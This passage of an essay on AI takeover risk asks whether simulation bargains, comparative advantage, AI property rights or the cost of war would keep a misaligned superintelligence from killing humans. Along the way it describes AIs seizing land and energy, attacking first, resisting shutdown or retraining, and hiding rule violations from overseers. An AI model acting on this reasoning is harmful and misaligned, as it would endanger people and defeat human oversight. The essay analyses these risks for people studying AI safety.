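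Greenblatt and Matolcsi found this figure much too pessimistic. Soares presumably thinks his work reduces the danger by more than one part in ten billion, and a very small amount of chance was enough for someone like him to be born. Soares answered that chance makes more difference the further back we go, but that people in a branch that split off long ago would have many more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

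Offers to spare humanity would also face competition. An AI that wanted paperclips might get a better offer from a distant AI that wanted staples. Aliens who were curious about humans might offer more for a perfect frozen copy than for a living population that would change over time. A victorious AI could also run its own simulations, designed to convince its earlier self that it could safely ignore simulations run by others.

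The successful humans also might not keep their promise. Matolcsi wants people to commit now, because he fears that once he and his friends are safe, he will no longer feel like giving up ten good planets. A commenter compared this to a child promising to spend all his future money on comic books, which he would ignore as an adult. Another commenter replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether the humans would keep their promise, but that the deal would be worth taking even if it put the chance at 50%.

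Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who would hopefully do something nice with them. But he thinks it is still fair to tell people that the AI would kill them, with this possibility as a caveat.

The arithmetic of the simulation argument is sound, but it applies only to an AI that acts on such reasoning before it is clever enough to recognize the test. Nobody knows whether a real one would. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail. He also admits that the plan would do little to protect people during the takeover. He would reduce the reward for every person killed, but an AI racing its rivals would still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, because the whole universe is worth far more to it than ten planets.

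## Could trade make humans worth keeping?

Matolcsi's plan depends on buyers in worlds that an AI can never visit. A more ordinary hope is that people will have something to sell an AI here on Earth. If the AI gained more by trading with people than by killing them, it would keep them alive even if it didn't care about them.

This hope usually rests on comparative advantage, the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's idea that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, who doesn't think comparative advantage will save us, explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

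| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total time without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total time with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours making 30 hotdogs and 8 hours making 30 buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20 hours on the same amounts. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and only 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and each country has 30 of both.

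Both countries gain from the trade because making a hotdog means giving up more buns in Freedonia than in Sylvania. In the time each needs to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. At two buns per hotdog, Freedonia does better to buy hotdogs and Sylvania to sell them.

The same reasoning holds however far ahead Freedonia gets. If it became a thousand times faster at making both foods, it would still gain from this trade, but it would save only 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. If it used its new speed to make thousands of times as much food, its trade with Sylvania would be a tiny part of its economy.

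### When taking beats trading

Ricardo's argument compares trading with leaving each other alone. It assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land, and that neither can replace the other with a cheaper supplier. Suppose instead that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland without a fight, and that the extra land would save it two hours. Trade saves it only one, so Freedonia would rather take the land, even though trade is still better than isolation.

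An AI could face the same choice. Imagine a man who lives off a small field and does work worth 10 units a day to an AI, which pays him 4. The AI gains 6 from the arrangement. If it covered his field with solar panels, it would gain 12 a day, and evicting him would use up the equivalent of 1. It prefers to evict him, because 11 is more than 6. In general, an indifferent AI will choose trade over seizure only if

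value of the work − payment > value of the land and energy − cost of taking them.

In this case the man couldn't save himself by working for nothing, since 10 is still less than 11. The AI might not have to break the law. If he rents the field, the AI can offer his landlord up to 12, while everything he produces for it is worth 10. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an optimistic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same worry that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough pay to eat.

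As a rough estimate of the real figures, feeding one person takes 100 kilowatts of sunlight, again assuming that growing food takes a thousand times the energy it contains. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that light would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for 1,000 artificial workers that each used as little power as a human brain, or 20 that each used a kilowatt. This leaves out the materials for the panels and machines, but a person would have to be very good at some kind of work to be worth more than all those workers.

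People would also have to be the cheapest supplier. Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to getting the $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much if a shop sold one for less. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with you once it can "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner", or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment.

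### Horses, cows and settlers

Yudkowsky says that Ricardo's law didn't keep horses out of the glue factory when cars arrived, because it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. The historian Matthew Lowenstein writes in *The Obsolescence of the Horse* that for nearly 6,000 years before then, economic growth gradually increased the demand for horses. Even railways increased it. They replaced horses on long routes, but they carried so much freight and so many passengers that people needed more horses for the short journeys at either end. Warnings that canals, railways or bicycles would make the horse obsolete seemed wrong.

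Then lorries, better roads and farm machinery took over almost all the work horses did. The United States had more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920 and about 3 million by 1970. Lowenstein points out that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep using huge areas of land to grow their feed.

His history is a good answer to the argument that machines will always create new work for people because they always have. It is less reliable as a forecast, because horses couldn't learn a new trade, negotiate or own property. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can specialize in what AIs do less well, and that they will own the wealth automation creates. If human labour ever became nearly worthless, ownership would matter more, since someone with shares in a robot factory could live on the dividends without working. But an indifferent AI would gain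 by cancelling those dividends, so the shares would protect their owner only as long as somebody could enforce the owner's rights.

Cows have done better than horses. Soares thinks this is partly because we can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces, and he suggests that cow numbers might collapse if we learn to grow meat without them. Even now, farmers breed cattle in large numbers to kill them. An AI that found people useful might likewise keep our species going on terms that no person would accept.

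European settlers and Native Americans are a closer comparison, since both sides could talk, make agreements and fight. They traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, and tribes sold a lot of land. But Yudkowsky notes that the tribes' labour was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, studied when settlers bought land and when they took it. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, they found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. In those years, settlers who wanted to take land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The Mexican War of the 1840s gave the country a standing army, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The number of settlers was also growing, so the army may not explain the whole change.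 Still, taking land by force now required much less from settlers, and neither side had become worse at negotiating.

Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that even in peaceful deals, the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. People who traded with a much stronger AI could likewise expect their terms to get worse for some time before the trading stopped.

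### Why we don't trade with ants

People often dismiss trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, argues that they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of work that we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks and chasing other insects off crops.

She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and might work for $5 a day. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at around 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

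We can't force ants to do useful work for us, and if we kill them, we get only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want, and because an ant may not be able to remember a deal for five minutes. If we could explain to ants that we'd give them a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI will be able to talk to us, so this obstacle won't arise.

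Grace is right that a weak creature can still be useful. But ants would be valuable to us because we can't build machines that small and skilful, whereas a superintelligence could presumably build machines at least as skilful as people. She concedes that we will eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us, though she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

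Getting out of the way takes no skill, so it is the service people could go on selling longest. In the ending of *AI 2027* where Consensus-1 kills people who are impeding its factories, it could have paid them to move. But it would have had no reason to pay more than it would cost to remove them by force, which was very little by then. They would also have needed somewhere to go, and it already wanted the places where they lived.

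### Contracts with machines

Among people, trade depends partly on courts that make both sides keep their promises. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to extend this protection to machines. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law gives humans and AIs a reason to attack each other. An AI is its maker's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. They illustrate the conflict with invented payoffs:

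| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

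Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a vaccine for some computing time, and courts could enforce a deal of that size. If each deal earns each side 3, then 1,667 deals will earn each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. They cite, among other evidence, a study of Indian cities that found less religious violence today where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trade. They admit that it would still make sense for a side to attack if it expected the other to attack. That is one reason they want to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith.

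The arithmetic is less secure than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal matters a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only

3 / r.

If r is 1%, the total never exceeds 300. It can pass 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%.

Their model also stops after a successful attack and gives the winner a final score of 5,000, but a real AI would go on using what it had captured. If it could then earn 1 per round by itself, it would have 5,000 + n after n rounds, compared with 3n from peaceful trade, so trade would be worth more after 2,500 rounds. But if it could earn 4 per round without people, it would have 5,000 + 4n, and trade would always be worth less. So the result depends on whether people add more than an AI could get by using their resources itself, as it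 did for the man with the field.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI might gain from trading with people for a very long time. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers.

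The lawyer is short of time, but an AI could copy itself, so it would run short of chips or energy. If it was short of chips, it would have plenty of food and electricity to give people in exchange for work. If it was short of energy, Salib and Goldstein say it would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They suggest that a more powerful AI might avoid an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That might work for some years. But an AI with plenty of energy could use it to make more chips and repair robots, and enough fusion reactors would overheat the planet.

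### What fighting wastes

Even an AI that had no use for human labour might want to avoid a war. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that each side has a 50% chance of winning and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side expects to get 0.5 × 80% = 40% by fighting, so both would be better off splitting everything equally. More generally, if the AI would win with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction d, the largest share the AI would let people keep is

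1 − p(1 − d).

This share is 60% in the example. If the AI is 99% sure to win and the war would destroy 1%, the share falls to about 2%.

But people could live on much less than 2%. Suppose a war would destroy nothing, and the AI had only a one-in-a-million chance of losing. It would still do better to give up anything less than a millionth of what it hoped to gain to avoid the war. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times as much light as the Earth receives. The risk of losing could protect people long after an AI became far stronger than they were.

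The deal works only if peace is safer for the AI than war. If the people it spared had more than a one-in-a-million chance of defeating it later, perhaps by building a rival, the AI would gain nothing from it. Both sides would need a settlement they could trust.

Human enemies often fail to reach such settlements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes the political scientist James Fearon's explanation. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to misrepresent them, and neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs with broadly human abilities. An AI's abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly, and its inner workings are hard to understand.

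Suppose that people and the AI are evenly matched today, but a sudden increase in the AI's power will make it 99% sure of winning a war next year. A war in either year would destroy 20% of all resources. Next year the AI will let people keep at most 20.8%, because it could expect 79.2% by fighting, whereas people can expect 40% by fighting now. People who realize this have a reason to attack at once, and an AI that expects them to has a reason to attack first. Fast economic growth might keep the peace. If total resources doubled within the year, 20.8% of them would equal 41.6% of today's total, which is more than people could expect from fighting now, though the AI would have to offer them the largest share it was willing to give.

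People could also try to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by going to war with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would deter an AI from attacking by threatening to cripple the production of advanced chips, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred attacks in the Cold War. This would work only as long as the AI needed chip factories that people could destroy.

### Would many AIs protect property?

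If there were many AIs of similar power, they would have a further reason to want peace, because without stable rules about who owned what, they would waste their resources fighting. An AI that let others rob people might wonder whether it would be robbed next. The AIs might also own a great deal under existing law by then, and reopening the question of who owned what could start the war they all wanted to avoid. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that law helps people and AIs settle on the same peaceful arrangement.

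But AIs could agree on a rule that protected only those able to retaliate. European governments did something like this in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, when they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African rulers. Lowenstein also doubts that competition among superintelligences would save us.

AIs might find it easier to trust one another than to trust people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes ways for AIs to make their promises believable, such as letting others inspect their inner workings or agreeing on the goals of a successor they train together. People can't let others inspect their minds in this way. So if AIs excluded us from their agreements, they wouldn't necessarily have less reason to trust each other.

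### When AIs stop needing people

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to restrain AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which could still lose a war. However, they write that we are "dead either way" if the first AI we consider giving rights to can already overpower humanity with ease and needs nothing from us, which is the kind of AI the elimination argument is about.

They suggest that an AI would have to be close to omnipotent before it had no reason to cooperate, but less power would be enough. In the field example, the AI benefited from the man's work but gained more by evicting him. An AI has no reason to cooperate if it can take people's resources with little effort and get more from those resources than from trade.

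People's bargaining position is strongest early on, while AIs still depend on human miners, engineers and power-station workers. As robots take over these jobs, human labour becomes less valuable to the AIs, and strikes and sabotage become less of a threat.

Property rights could speed this up, since an AI could spend its earnings on robots and factories. Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to attack without risk, and that people would then have a worse chance than if it had attacked at the start. They would therefore bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought an AI to being ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet.

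Rules like these could give people years to learn how to build AIs with better goals. But people would have to detect violations and be strong enough to collect the fines, and an AI planning to attack would have a strong reason to hide its violations until people could no longer collect them.
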